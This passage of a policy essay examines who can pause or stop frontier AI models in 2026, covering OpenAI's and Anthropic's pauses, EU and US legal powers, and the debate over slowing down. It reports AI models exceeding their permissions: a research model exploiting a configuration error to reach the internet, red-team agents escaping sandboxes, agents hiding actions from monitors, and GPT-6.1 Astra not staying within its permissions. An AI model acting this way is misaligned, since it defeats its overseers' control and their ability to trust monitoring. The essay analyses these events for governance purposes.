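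This resembles a clinical stopping rule in that the people who want to continue have to prove that continuing is safe. On 27 June the burden had effectively been on those who wanted to stop, when on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test that led to the attack. An hour is also much shorter than the days the agents spent inside Hugging Face.

But the rule has two weaknesses. OpenAI pages three teams without saying publicly which of them makes the final decision, so each may wait for another to act. The rule also depends on the monitors detecting what happens. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw that affected its production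 safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI then set teams of AI agents to attack its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws.

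OpenAI fixed the problems found and resumed training on 1 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That wording does not rule out routes that take more effort to exploit. Restarting may still have been sensible, since no computer network is perfectly secure, but OpenAI wanted to resume and was also the one judging whether it was ready. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks later.

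Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the best of these decisions by the standard of condition 3, because OpenAI tested the model and found a fault before the public had it. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but its researchers raised concerns, and in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. According to Beaumont, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar".

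Even so, in the statement Beaumont reports, Jain doesn't say what the standard was. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, outsiders needed both models' scores on the same tests, which a monitoring committee would have had, to know whether it had met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed or whether the standard had changed.

### Training stopped while releases went on

Van de Poel's experiment takes place in society, so condition 3 is about stopping what reaches the public. Most of the 2026 pauses, however, concerned training and testing inside the companies. During OpenAI's pause, from about 20 September to 1 October, the company launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna and described the always-on agents that run on Astra. A week after the restart, it began offering GPT-6 in ChatGPT worldwide.

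There is a case for this order of priorities, because the incidents behind the pauses happened in research environments, where models ran with fewer safeguards than in products, and because the released models were older than the ones in training. But if a company doesn't fully understand why its latest models keep looking for ways out, it has at least some reason to release related models more slowly.

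Anthropic's decision in November covered more of the experiment, because it paused the general release of new advanced models as well as delaying training, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from extending its models' abilities to projects such as alignment, and that its existing models stayed available. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

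Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its promise to do so. No incident prompted the pause, and the company went ahead even though Amodei wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This suggests the company is willing to stop, but it also shows that the written policy had little to do with the decision. A company that stops only because its present leaders want to may not stop under different leaders, or under the same ones after a bad quarter.

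Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of work on those models. Another replied that an insider would expose such a public lie. That is probably right, but it means relying on a whistleblower for something an outside monitor could check.

By early December 2026, OpenAI was training and releasing models again. Anthropic was selling its existing models, but its next one was on hold until January.

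### Who else can stop a release

The European Commission has the clearest legal power to stop a deployment. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce serious risks. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

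The Commission is independent of the developers, as a monitoring committee should be. But the Act doesn't specify any result that would require the Commission to act, and an investigation could easily take longer than a model stays at the frontier. A withdrawal would also apply only to the European market.

American states can punish a developer more easily than they can stop it from releasing a model. Under California's SB 53, a violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, a trivial sum for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated a version much closer to California's law, and that version takes effect in January 2027.

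Courts can go further and order a company to change or stop what it is doing. California's attorney general is asking a court to order changes at OpenAI. But a court acts only when somebody sues and the law supports their claim, and this case came four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

The fastest stop so far came from the federal government, whose order about foreign users led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 three days after launch. The case shows that an outside authority can halt a frontier model quickly, but it is a poor example of a stopping rule. Anthropic could not have known beforehand which finding would trigger the order, and other models with the same weakness stayed available.

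The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weak compared with these powers. Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is not legally enforceable. An auditor might well discover that a company had broken its own rules, but the accord gives nobody the power to hold back the model.

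### Calls to slow down

The people with the most control over the pace of AI development have asked for limits on it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", according to The Straits Times. Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He later summarised it as calling for evaluators inside the companies, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace together, and for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

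Amodei considers stopping AI altogether infeasible and undesirable. His November essay instead outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. It would let government agencies or licensed third parties block the training or release of a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

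This is much closer to the clinical model than anything in force in the United States, because it combines limits set in advance with an outside judge. Amodei would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic has imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself, presumably because its rivals have promised nothing similar.

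Under OpenAI's rival proposal of 30 November, the developers would agree on thresholds among themselves. Diario TI points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance and what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity, the proposed measure, is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures, which is useful, but they come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

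Trump rejects binding limits. In September he promised never to "stifle" AI, said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. David Sacks mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

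The better argument on Trump's side is competition with China, and Amodei's own figures give it some force. He says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Chinese companies didn't slow down, a six-week delay across the American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The United States could take several such pauses and stay ahead, but not an open-ended one. That is a reason to use the time carefully and to reach an agreement with China. It isn't a reason to rule out pauses altogether, especially since a stolen model would erase the lead anyway, and Anthropic delayed partly to improve security.

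In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a company can hold back a model without being forced to. They show less about what a company will do when holding back means falling behind competitors, which is when voluntary caution is hardest and a stopping rule would matter most. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

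Condition 9 has the same gap. Each company can say who may stop its own model, but nobody is responsible for stopping the series. If OpenAI withdrew every GPT-6 model, Anthropic and Google would still be selling their own models.

### Has the balance shifted?

OpenAI said in 2023 that some harms could change its plans for continuous deployment, including helping malicious actors and accelerating an unsafe race. It has since released a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also wants shared standards because it loses ground to competitors when it is cautious, which comes close to saying that the unsafe race has begun.

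OpenAI has changed its plans, but mostly for training. It monitors its models more closely, halts suspicious work sooner and reserves the most dangerous cyber abilities for approved users. It has continued to deploy several models a season. The main exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, which delayed the series by weeks.

Altman would probably answer that the benefits still far outweigh the harms, as he said in October. He may be right, but nobody can check that against the 2023 promise, because OpenAI never said how it would weigh benefits against harms. In the same statement, OpenAI called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or "pull a model from production use". More than three years later, it was still asking its competitors to help write the first such standard.
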